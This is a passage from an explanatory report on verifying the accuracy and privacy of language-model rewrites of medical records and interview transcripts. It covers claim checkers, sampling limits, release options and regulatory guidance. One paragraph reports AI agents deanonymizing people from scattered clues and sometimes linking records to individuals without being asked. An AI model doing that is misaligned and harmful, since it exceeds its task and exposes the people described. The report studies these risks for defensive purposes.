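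FActScore also relies on assumptions that may not hold for a medical file. It weights every claim equally, although a wrong number of falls matters more than a wrong decade of age. It relies on the source being consistent, but one note may mention two falls and another three. The rewrite can't be faithful to both, so a person has to decide which note to trust. For deciding whether to release the rewrite, the list of failed claims is more useful than the percentage of supported claims.

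Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. The automatic version estimated each model's overall score to within 2 percentage points. Its verdicts on individual claims can be less accurate than that, because opposite errors cancel out in the score. A checker that wrongly accepts 10 claims out of 100 and wrongly rejects 10 others makes 20 errors but still gets the overall score exactly right. An overall score is good enough for comparing two rewriting systems, but a clinic about to publish one record needs the individual verdicts to be right.

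### Entailment models and newer checkers

Many early checkers were small models trained to classify pairs of sentences. Given a source and a claim, they estimate the probabilities that the source entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Most inventions fall into the third category, so a program that looks only for contradictions will miss an addition like "caused by dizziness," which doesn't conflict with anything in the record.

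*Faithful by Design* (2026) found that unsupported claims were the most common failure in summaries of clinical trials, but the average entailment score had almost no correlation with them (−0.058). The paper attributes this to the score measuring whether a sentence was consistent with the source, not whether its content came from there. It recommends using such scores for screening and having human reviewers check for unsupported claims. An organization using an entailment model should count "neither" as a failure and check claims one at a time, because an average over a document can hide a single bad claim.

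Developers then trained small models on synthetic examples to check claims against documents. According to Hobbs and Hinson, one of them, MiniCheck, matched GPT-4 at this task in 2024. In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which return a choice and a probability instead of text. General language models can also check claims if prompted to give a verdict on each one.

Researchers compare checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its measure is balanced accuracy:

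> balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) ÷ 2

A checker that accepts every claim scores 50% on this benchmark. *HalluGuard* (October 2025) listed Qwen3-32B, an open model, at 77.6%. In November 2026, the best published system, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson also report 79.5%, on 29,320 claims, for GauntletScore, which is made by the company they work for. GauntletScore combines three models and counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. Progress on this benchmark has been slower than on most language model tasks.

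Balanced accuracy is hard to interpret for a release, where most claims are supported. Two of the models in GauntletScore, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. Suppose a set of rewrites contains 1,000 claims, of which 30 are unsupported. A checker with those rates would catch 20 of the 30, miss 10, and wrongly flag about 107 supported claims, so about one flag in six would be a real error.

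Checkers with similar overall scores can also miss very different numbers of errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a decision model called Jev on 495 claims. GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 73.8% and Jev 73.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But GPT-6 Astra accepted 28 of the 198 unsupported claims (14.1%), while Jev accepted 46 (23.2%). Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims and GPT-6 Astra about $9.

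A clinic should choose a checker by its rate of missed errors, because a missed error goes into the release, while a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes. At $9 per thousand claims, the better checker would also be far cheaper than the reviewer.

Running two checkers can reduce the reviewer's work. When GauntletScore's first two models were both highly confident that the source supported a claim, the verdict was right 98.7% of the time. This happened for only a fifth of the claims, so the rest still needed further checking. That share would probably be higher for lightly edited records, where most claims repeat the source almost word for word, but nobody has measured it for privacy rewriting.

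A simple program can help check numbers by listing every figure in the rewrite that doesn't occur in the source. It would flag a changed dose, but it would also flag every age band, and it would miss "a single fall" unless it were programmed to recognize number words.

### Agreement between checkers and people

How far a checker agrees with people depends heavily on the model and the task. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa (κ), which removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

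> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In Ramesh and colleagues' study of models trained under differential privacy, an automatic judge and two annotators assessed whether the source supported each claim. Agreement between the judge and each annotator, measured by κ, was 0.23 to 0.49, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the judge and an annotator each accept half of the claims, a κ in that range means they agree on about 62% to 75% of them.

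The judge agreed least with the annotators on text from the private model, with κ of 0.23 and 0.34, compared with 0.49 and 0.48 for the model trained without DP. The annotators agreed with each other more on the private model's claims (0.73) than on the other model's (0.57), so those claims were, if anything, easier for people to check. The difficulty was therefore in the judge, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Checking a new kind of rewrite with an old judge can give misleading results.

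A stronger judge did much better on medical claims. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with physicians on 91.3% of 300 claims (κ = 0.82). Most disagreements were about small inferences, of which the physicians accepted 82% and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. For example, one source warned against a drug if a measure of kidney function was below 30, and the claim was that a patient with a value of 72 needed no change of dose. For privacy rewriting, GPT-5.5's stricter judgment is preferable in the first round, as long as a clinician then rules on what it flags.

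Agreement between two models is weaker evidence, because both could make the same mistake, such as accepting whatever is clinically likely. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled 797 facts without seeing an automatic system's labels and agreed with them on 88.0%.

A checker with a good average score can still be weak on one type of error. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study of five model judges in which even the best matched clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. For rewriting, that means testing separately whether the checker catches wrong numbers, reversed negations and invented causes.

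### Planting known errors

An organization can measure how well its checking procedure works without knowing where the real errors are. Someone inserts false statements into copies of the rewritten documents, keeps a list of those statements, and runs the whole procedure on the copies. The share of inserted errors the procedure finds is an estimate of the share of real errors it finds.

Suppose the clinic plants 50 errors and the procedure finds 40, or 80%. In the same run, it flags 30 other statements that a clinician confirms are false. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 37 real errors in total (30 ÷ 0.8), and the procedure missed about seven. With only 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which means about 34 to 45 real errors.

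The estimate is only as good as the planted errors. A clinic that plants absurdities, such as bird flu in place of a broken arm, will think its checker is excellent. The planted errors should resemble what models really do, with the same mix of types if the clinic knows it. Fictional results for the 50 errors might look like this:

| Type of planted error | Example | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
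| Number | Two falls become three | 10 | 10 |
| Negation | "Denies" becomes "reports" | 10 | 9 |
| Role or status | "Stopped" becomes "plans to stop" | 10 | 8 |
| Time order | The falls move to after the treatment | 10 | 7 |
| Cause | Dizziness explains a fall | 10 | 6 |

The overall rate is 80%, but if most of the real errors are invented causes, the relevant rate is closer to 60%. In that case, 30 confirmed errors would suggest about 50 in total. The table also shows where human review would help most. The clinic could have a person read every sentence that contains "because", "due to" or "caused by".

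Some evidence suggests that results on artificial tests carry over to natural errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compared 14 models on a benchmark for detecting hallucinations and found that their scores correlated strongly with how well they detected naturally occurring ones. The checker that does better on the test is therefore usually better in practice, but one that finds 80% of planted errors may not find 80% of real ones. If the planted errors seem easy, the clinic should treat its estimate of errors as a minimum.

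The planted errors have to go into the rewritten text, not into the list of claims, or the test won't cover the diff and the splitting. The test should also include some correct generalizations, to measure how many the checker wrongly flags. Human reviewers can take the same test, ideally without knowing which documents contain planted errors. The clinic has to discard the altered copies afterwards, because a planted error that reaches the release is as harmful as any other.

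### Keeping the source private during the check

The checker has to read the source, which is the text the clinic is trying to protect. If the checker is an outside company's model, the clinic has to disclose Maria Lund's record to find out whether a rewrite of it is safe to disclose. Loiseau and colleagues call this a fundamental contradiction in anonymization systems that depend on commercial models.

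The GDPR and HIPAA both allow a hospital to send health records to an outside company under a suitable contract. Dorémus and colleagues are therefore too broad when they write that sending these records to outside servers violates many data protection laws, most notably those two. Even with a contract, the company could have a data breach, and patients may not expect the transfer. The Bordeaux team processed all its records on a secure local server.

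Masking names before sending the record reduces the exposure, but the remaining text can still identify someone, as the attacks on the Anthropic interviews showed. Masking also prevents the checker from comparing the masked details.

Running the checker locally reduces accuracy less than one might expect. Qwen3-32B, which an organization can run on its own hardware, scored only about two percentage points below the best checkers of November 2026 on LLM-AggreFact. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore that can use open models for both splitting and checking. Very small models are riskier, as the low agreement in Ramesh and colleagues' study shows. A clinic that can only run a very small model can compensate by having a person check more claims, and can use planted errors to find out how many more.

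Checking can also leak private information in two less obvious ways. Some checkers search the web for evidence, including GauntletScore in normal use, though Hobbs and Hinson turned this off for the benchmark. A search for "pediatric nurse Tromsø sertraline falls" would give a search company most of the record, and the results couldn't confirm a private fact anyway. The checker's log is also sensitive because it pairs each claim with the source passage behind it. The clinic should protect the log as carefully as the record, and account for the log when it tells patients or regulators that it has deleted the source.

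### Synthetic text has no source to compare

The procedure doesn't work for synthetic records, because none of them corresponds to a single real record. An organization can test only whether each record is plausible and whether the whole set resembles the originals.

Internal contradictions are the easiest problem to find. Xin and colleagues print a medical record written by a model trained under DP with ε = 3. In it, a 21-year-old patient's physical examination "reveals no abnormalities", but the record then lists a racing pulse, tenderness throughout the back and limbs, and a growth found during an abdominal examination. It also gives a temperature of 37.7°C as 100.4°F and a weight of 62 kg as 139 lb, when the correct conversions are 99.9°F and 137 lb. A program can check conversions and a language model can look for contradictions, both without the source.

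A checker can also compare general medical statements with a reference work. For example, a synthetic record that describes sertraline as an antibiotic is wrong regardless of who the patient is.

To check the synthetic set as a whole, Xin and colleagues compared how WildChat conversations were distributed across categories before and after synthesis. On their scale, 1 means the distribution is unchanged, and 0 means it is as far off as an even spread across categories would be. Synthetic conversations scored 0.63 without DP and −0.46 with DP at ε = 3, so the DP set matched the original distribution less well than an even spread would. Coherence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.28 to 1.63.

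A synthetic dataset can match the real data's totals and still lose the relationships between details. Suppose that out of 1,000 real patients, 100 take sertraline, 100 have fallen, and 30 are in both groups. A synthetic set of the same size could also have 100 sertraline patients and 100 falls, but only 10 patients in both groups. The synthetic patients on sertraline would then fall no more often than anyone else, and a study of side effects would miss the link. The organization has to test the combinations that researchers will study, but it can't anticipate all of them.

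Synthetic records still need the privacy test, because one may be close to a real record. For the exam patients, Xin and colleagues' attacker could infer 48% of the original information from synthetic records made without DP, and 10% or less from those made with it. But at those DP settings, the synthetic descriptions didn't help a model answer the exam questions. It chose the right answer 41% to 42% of the time with them, compared with 44% with no patient description.

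## Deciding whether to release

After checking its rewritten records, a clinic still has to decide whether they are good enough to publish. That depends on what readers will do with them, so the clinic should work in this order:

1. Name the intended use and the claims that must be true for it.
2. Set the error rate that this use can tolerate.
3. Compare a random sample of each type of document with the sources.
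4. Repair what failed, then test the repaired text for both truth and privacy.
5. Choose whether to release the text, redact parts of it, restrict access, publish only totals or withhold everything.
6. Tell readers how the text was made and how often it is wrong.

### The use and the claims it depends on

Loiseau and colleagues recommend writing two specifications before processing any text, one for what the rewrite must protect and one for what it must preserve. For a study of side effects, the clinic has to protect the patient's name, exact age, job and town. It has to preserve the drug, the number of falls, the order of events and whether the patient stopped treatment.

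Some details belong in both specifications. The month Maria Lund stopped taking sertraline could help a colleague recognize her, but researchers studying withdrawal need to know when things happened. If her file has the dates, the rewrite could give the number of weeks between events instead. Details that are in neither specification can be left out, which leaves fewer statements to check.

A text can be good enough for one use but not another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) distinguishes accuracy from utility in its draft guidelines on differential privacy. An inaccurate statistic can still reveal a large difference between two populations, and accurate data can be useless if the important parts are redacted.

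### Setting the tolerance first

The tolerable error rate depends on the harm an error could do. A wrong dose could injure a patient if a doctor relied on it, and an invented criminal allegation could ruin the life of someone a reader recognizes. A slightly more formal tone makes no difference to a researcher who counts falls. A clinic might set limits like these, which are only illustrations:

| Kind of error | Largest acceptable share of documents | What to check |
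|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or invented criminal allegation | None | Every such statement in every document |
| Wrong number, order or cause of falls | 1% | A large random sample |
| Changed tone | 10% | A small random sample |

For studies that count symptoms, the clinic can work out an error limit from the size of the effect researchers are looking for. Suppose the model adds dizziness to 0.2% of the records that don't mention it and never drops a true mention. If 5% of patients are dizzy, the share of records mentioning dizziness rises by only 0.19 percentage points, which wouldn't hide a two-point difference between drugs. If 0.5% of patients are dizzy, the same error rate makes 28% of the mentions false.

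The clinic should write down its error limits before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent months on a release and then finds errors in 2% of documents will be tempted to decide that 2% is acceptable.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose reviewers compare 300 randomly chosen documents with their sources and find no errors. If a share p of all the documents had errors, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p is 1%, so the 95% upper limit on the share of documents with errors is about 1%. At that limit, a release of 10,000 documents would still contain about 100 with errors.

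For a sample with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of documents gives nearly the same limit. It rises quickly if the reviewers do find errors:

| Bad documents found in 300 | 95% upper limit | Bad documents this allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 1 | 1.6% | About 160 |
| 3 | 2.6% | About 260 |
| 6 | 3.9% | About 390 |

Correcting the errors in the sample doesn't fix the rest of the release. If reviewers find and repair three bad documents in a sample of 300, the other 9,700 probably still include about 97 bad ones. The clinic has to change the method, rerun it on every document and draw a new sample.

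A method that spoils 1% of documents has about a 5% chance of producing a sample of 300 with no spoiled documents. If the clinic draws ten separate samples and reports only the best, the chance of reporting a clean sample rises to about 40%. The clinic should therefore decide in advance how many samples to draw, and report all of them.

Sampling can't rule out very rare errors unless reviewers read a large share of the documents. To be 95% confident that no more than about 10 of 10,000 documents are bad, they would have to read about 2,600 and find nothing wrong. If only one document were bad, they would have to read 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it. This is why the table of tolerances requires checking every dose and every criminal allegation. A program can list the doses, and a language model can flag possible allegations for a person to review.

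### Missed errors and rare documents

These limits assume that the reviewers catch every error in the documents they read. If they catch only some, the clinic has to divide the limit by the share they catch:

> upper limit with no errors found ≈ 3 ÷ (documents checked × share of bad documents caught)

If the procedure catches 80% of bad documents and finds none in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the share of bad documents is 1.25%, or about 125 in 10,000. Finding none in a sample of 375 would lower the limit to 1%.

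The 80% detection rate is an estimate. Finding 40 of the 50 planted errors in the earlier example was compatible with a true rate as low as 67%. A cautious clinic would use 67%, which gives a limit of about 1.5%. It would also have a person confirm every flag before counting it, because false alarms would make the release look worse than it is.

A random sample can also miss a problem in a rare type of document. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 records are psychiatric discharge letters, and the model introduces errors into 30% of them and into no other records. The overall error rate is then only 0.6%, within the 1% tolerance. A sample of 300 would include about six of these letters, and there is a 12% chance that all six would be error-free. Even then, the upper limit on the error rate for these letters would be about 39%.

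So the clinic needs a separate sample of the letters. If reviewers check 51 of the 200 letters and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 10 of the 200 contain errors. Records in a minority language, unusually long files and records of patients with rare diseases also need their own samples.

Rare documents, which a random sample is least likely to include, often need more alteration too. Gary Howarth, one of the scientists behind the US guidelines, says in a NIST announcement that small groups tend to stand out and that protecting them may require more noise.

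### Testing truth and privacy together

Correcting a false detail can make a person identifiable again. Suppose a rewrite describes Maria Lund as an office worker and omits when she stopped treatment, and 60 people fit the description. One reviewer corrects "office worker" to "nurse", and another restores "in spring 2024" because a researcher needs the date. If each detail fits one in ten of these people, either change alone leaves about six candidates, but both together probably leave only Lund.

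Each repair calls for a new re-identification test of the whole document, because testing the restored details one at a time would miss what they reveal together. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents identified people by combining scattered clues with public information. In a test on film ratings that Netflix had published without names, the agents identified 79.2% of the people from the sparsest clues, compared with 56.0% for an older matching program. In another test, they sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked to identify anyone.

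The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organizations to run a "motivated intruder" test. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes an intruder who is reasonably competent, can use the internet and public records, and may question people who know the patient. The ICO says this intruder could be a stalker or an estranged partner, and could use AI chatbots. A clinic should therefore test what one of Lund's colleagues could work out, as well as what a stranger could find online.

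Sample size also limits what this test can show. If an attacker identifies nobody in 300 documents, up to about 1% of the people in the release could still be identifiable by that attacker, and a stronger attacker might identify more.

Repairing and retesting need not go on forever. If no true wording is safe, however broad, the reviewer can delete the detail.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

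Anthropic published its 1,250 interviews on December 4, 2025, after redacting some details. Among the 125 interviews with scientists, Tianshi Li found 24 that mentioned published work and matched six of them to specific publications. According to *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. The interview method added to the risk because the AI interviewer's follow-up questions sometimes drew out details that made a project recognizable.

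Li reported the problem to Anthropic the next day and suggested hiding the transcripts and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic then clarified the data set's description but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026.

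A spokesperson quoted in Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) said that participants knew their answers would be public, and that Anthropic follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

Consent is a serious defense of release, since people may choose to speak publicly. But the script for the general workforce group promised not to attribute answers to anyone personally, and people can't properly accept a risk they have reason to think is absent. Some interviewees also criticized colleagues, who had not consented to anything. Others admitted doubting their own technical skills or described using AI in ways that might break their employers' rules.

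The case also shows why the results of a privacy test go out of date. Li rejected one close match because the interviewee's main project seemed to still be under review, but expected identification to become likely once the paper appeared. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes how other researchers soon used a different system to try to identify 33 of the scientists from the same transcripts.

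The transcripts were accurate because they contained the participants' own words. Rewriting them would have protected the participants better but introduced errors. Even with AURA, the best method in the later tests, raters found something false in about one passage in eight. For research on how people use AI at work, restricting access to the most recognizable interviews was probably the sensible choice.

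Anthropic has since piloted another arrangement, called Anthropic Insights, in which it ran analyses of user conversations from April and May 2026 for outside partners Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR. Each analysis covered about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the setup of each one beforehand. Researchers can learn a good deal this way without anyone publishing the conversations, but they depend on the company to run the analysis correctly.

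### Five possible outcomes

Public release is the hardest outcome to reverse. The ICO warns that an organization can almost never retract published data if people later turn out to be identifiable. The same is true of false statements, because other people may already have copied the file. The clinic can choose a more limited option if the text fails either test:

| Outcome | When it fits | Main drawback |
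|---|---|---|
| Release the text | Every document type passes both tests | The clinic can't take it back |
| Redact the failing spans | Errors occur in a kind of statement that software can find | The text loses content and needs new tests |
| Restrict access | The text is useful but too risky to publish | Fewer people can use it |
| Publish only aggregates | Readers need counts or averages | Nobody can study individual accounts |
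| Withhold everything | No other option is safe enough | Nobody outside learns anything from the records |

Redacting only the errors found in a sample leaves similar errors in the unread documents. Redaction works better when the errors follow a pattern. If most of them are invented causes, a program can search all 10,000 records for phrases such as "caused by" and "due to" and remove the explanations. Researchers then lose the true causes along with the false ones, but they can still count falls.

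Aggregate statistics can be more private and more accurate than rewritten text. In the earlier example, 500 of a hospital's 10,000 records mentioned dizziness, but 640 did after rewriting. The hospital could instead count the original records that mention dizziness and add random noise to the total. A standard method, the Laplace mechanism, satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 if each patient can change the count by at most one. The published number would then be between 497 and 503 about 95% of the time.

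That accuracy depends on asking few questions. Ten such counts from the same records would have a total ε of 10. To keep the total at 1, each count would need an ε of 0.1, and noise would usually change it by up to 30. This barely affects a count of 500 but makes a count of 8 meaningless, so aggregates work badly for rare diseases. They also can't show why patients distrust a drug or how a scientist decides when to use AI.

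Withholding can be right even after earlier releases went well. The ICO describes a public authority that answered a researcher's yearly requests for statistics about a program three times and refused the fourth. By then, the program had fewer participants, a high-profile event had given people more reason to identify them, and news reports had made that easier. But withholding can also cause harm, because a dangerous side effect may take longer to discover if nobody can study the clinic's records.

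### Letting approved researchers read the originals

In a secure reading environment, approved researchers study the original records, so rewriting can't introduce errors into what they read. The hospital or a trusted partner controls the system. Researchers can't take the records away, and staff check their tables and quotations before release. The ICO calls one version of this a trusted research environment and notes that controlling access can reduce the risk of identification and may allow the data to include more detail.

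The strongest argument for this arrangement is that no model has altered the evidence. A researcher who reads that Maria Lund fell twice doesn't have to wonder whether a rewriter changed the number. If a result looks surprising, the researcher can reread the notes behind it. The hospital can also record who opened which file and withdraw access, which it can't do with a public download.

There are good objections to giving researchers secure access to the original records instead of releasing a rewritten data set. Researchers would see identifiable records, which some patients would dislike, and a dishonest researcher or a hacker could still leak them. Secure systems cost money, and approval can take months. Scientists without the right affiliation may never get access, which makes it harder for outsiders to check published results. A rewritten data set is available to many more people.

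A hospital can let researchers explore a rewritten version first and then ask to repeat the final analysis on the originals. If the rewritten records suggest that patients on sertraline are dizzy more often than others, researchers can use the originals to check whether the model created the pattern. For medical and court records, where a small factual error can change the conclusion, this is usually a better plan than trying to make a public rewrite good enough for every purpose.

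The hospital then has to keep the originals, so under the ICO's guidance it still holds personal data, even if the released version is anonymous for its readers.

### What people want for their own text

People offered privatized versions of their own messages mostly prefer the original. In *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues, 2025), 721 people from 41 countries imagined either asking ChatGPT about a medical condition or booking a doctor's appointment through a chatbot. They used a slider to choose which of five versions of their message would be stored, from heavily altered to unchanged. They were told that their choice would not affect the quality of the chatbot's reply.

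| Version | Share of 7,210 choices |
|---|---|
| Unchanged original | 59.1% |
| Lightly altered | 22.5% |
| Moderately altered | 11.2% |
| Strongly altered | 4.9% |
| Most strongly altered | 2.3% |

The participants were concerned about privacy, averaging 6.18 out of 7 on a questionnaire about it, higher than the participants in two earlier studies. But the differentially private methods often produced broken sentences, and people accepted more alteration from methods that wrote more natural text. One participant wrote, "I chose the sentences which made the most sense written down."

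The choice of method had a small effect, but a larger one than the message's sensitivity or the reason someone wanted the data. Meisenbacher and colleagues caution that some participants may have misunderstood the task. The messages were also all about health, and nearly a third of the participants lived in South Africa.

The results don't show that people would accept fluent text that is false. The study didn't ask participants to look for invented facts, and their reactions to garbled sentences are a poor guide to how they would react to invented facts. An organization that chooses the method with the most natural output because people prefer natural prose may give them a believable but false account of themselves.

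Where possible, an organization should show the rewritten text to the people it describes before release. An interviewee knows whether "I recently finished a research project" is true and which colleagues might recognize the story. The organization still needs to compare the text with the source, since people forget details and may not notice a small change. Asking people to review the text would be practical for many interview studies, but not for 10,000 old medical records. Anthropic has since used its interviewer with almost 81,000 people, and says it tells them how it plans to use their answers before they agree to take part.

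### What to publish with the data

Readers can't see the originals, so they need to know how the text was made and how often it is wrong. A fictional note for the clinic's release might read:

> A language model rewrote these 10,000 records in October 2026 to hide who they describe. We replaced exact ages with ten-year bands and jobs with broader categories. Reviewers compared 300 random records with the originals and found false statements in three, two with an invented cause and one with a wrong number. Up to about 4% of records may contain a false statement, allowing for chance and for errors our reviewers missed. These records should not be quoted as patients' or doctors' words or used to make decisions about individuals. Readers can report a possible error by sending us the record number.

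A real note should also name the model, its version and the method, and link to the instructions the model received. If a later study finds that this model tends to add side effects, readers will know that their data could have the same problem. If the clinic sampled some document types separately, the note should give a rate for each type, because a researcher studying psychiatric letters can't rely on an average made up mostly of routine checkups.

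The 4% is the upper limit of 2.6% for three errors in 300, divided by the lowest plausible detection rate of 67%. Publishing only the observed 1% would make the records look more reliable than the evidence supports. The types of error matter too, because two invented causes should concern anyone studying why patients fell, but not someone who only wants to know which drugs the patients took.

The ban on quotation is necessary even when a rewrite is faithful. If an interviewee said "my supervisor suggested this" and the rewrite changes it to "someone I worked with suggested this", the new sentence is true, but the interviewee never said it. Decisions about individuals are a separate danger. An insurer who recognizes Maria Lund could deny her cover because of an illness the model invented. A note can't stop someone determined to misuse the data, but for a restricted release, the clinic can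 put the same limits in a contract.

Correcting a released file can reveal what the rewrite was hiding. If the clinic announces that record 417 should say "nurse" instead of "teacher", everyone learns the patient's real occupation. Replacing the file quietly also reveals it to anyone who compares the two versions. The clinic should test each correction for privacy together with the old version, and delete the false detail instead of correcting it if the true one would expose someone. It should also number each version and tell known users when a correction could change their results.

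### What official guidance asks

Official privacy guidance gives organizations much more help with protecting people's privacy than with keeping text accurate. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) is the final version of the US guidelines, NIST SP 800-226. According to Howarth, the changes from the 2023 draft made the language more precise. The draft treats ε of 1 or less as conservative and warns that larger values may not give meaningful privacy. It also tells readers to check whose data the guarantee protects, and whether it covers a whole person or only one event.

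The draft discusses accuracy only as the distance between a published number and the true one. That works for a count of 503 when the true count is 500, but there is no such distance between "stopped taking sertraline" and "started taking insulin". Its section on text, images and video covers how hard it is to decide whose privacy is at stake when, for example, one person's email describes another, but it sets no test for whether a rewritten sentence is still true.

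NIST also advises government agencies, in SP 800-188, to consider their goals and the risks before de-identifying data, and then to choose a way to share it, such as publishing de-identified records, publishing synthetic ones or answering queries. This fits the sequence here, but choosing how to share data doesn't establish whether the shared text is accurate.

The ICO published its guidance on March 28, 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. It covers free text as well as tables. In *About this guidance*, the ICO says that the guidance is not a statutory code and that organizations face no penalty for ignoring its recommendations if they comply with the law in another way. The guidance is under review because of a 2025 change in UK data law.

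The ICO asks organizations to choose how they will release the data, test whether people are identifiable, make adjustments and document the decision. They should test again before giving new recipients access, and when new attacks or related data sets appear. In *What accountability and governance measures do we need?*, the ICO recommends recording the reasoning in a data protection impact assessment, a formal review of the risks to people. A clinic could put its error tolerances and sampling results in the same document.

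For interviews and reports, the ICO suggests removing identifiers, using more general terms, changing details such as precise places and dates, or generating synthetic text. A changed date may be false where a more general term would still be true, but the guidance doesn't include a check that either is accurate. The closest it has to such a check are warnings that too much noise can make data unusable, and that swapping values between records is unsuitable when the relationships between them matter. An organization can therefore follow the guidance and still publish a record that gives an invented cause for a fall.

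A false record can pass the tests in the EDPB's draft guidelines, though the EU may still add something on this point. The draft was open for comment until October 30, 2026, according to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026).
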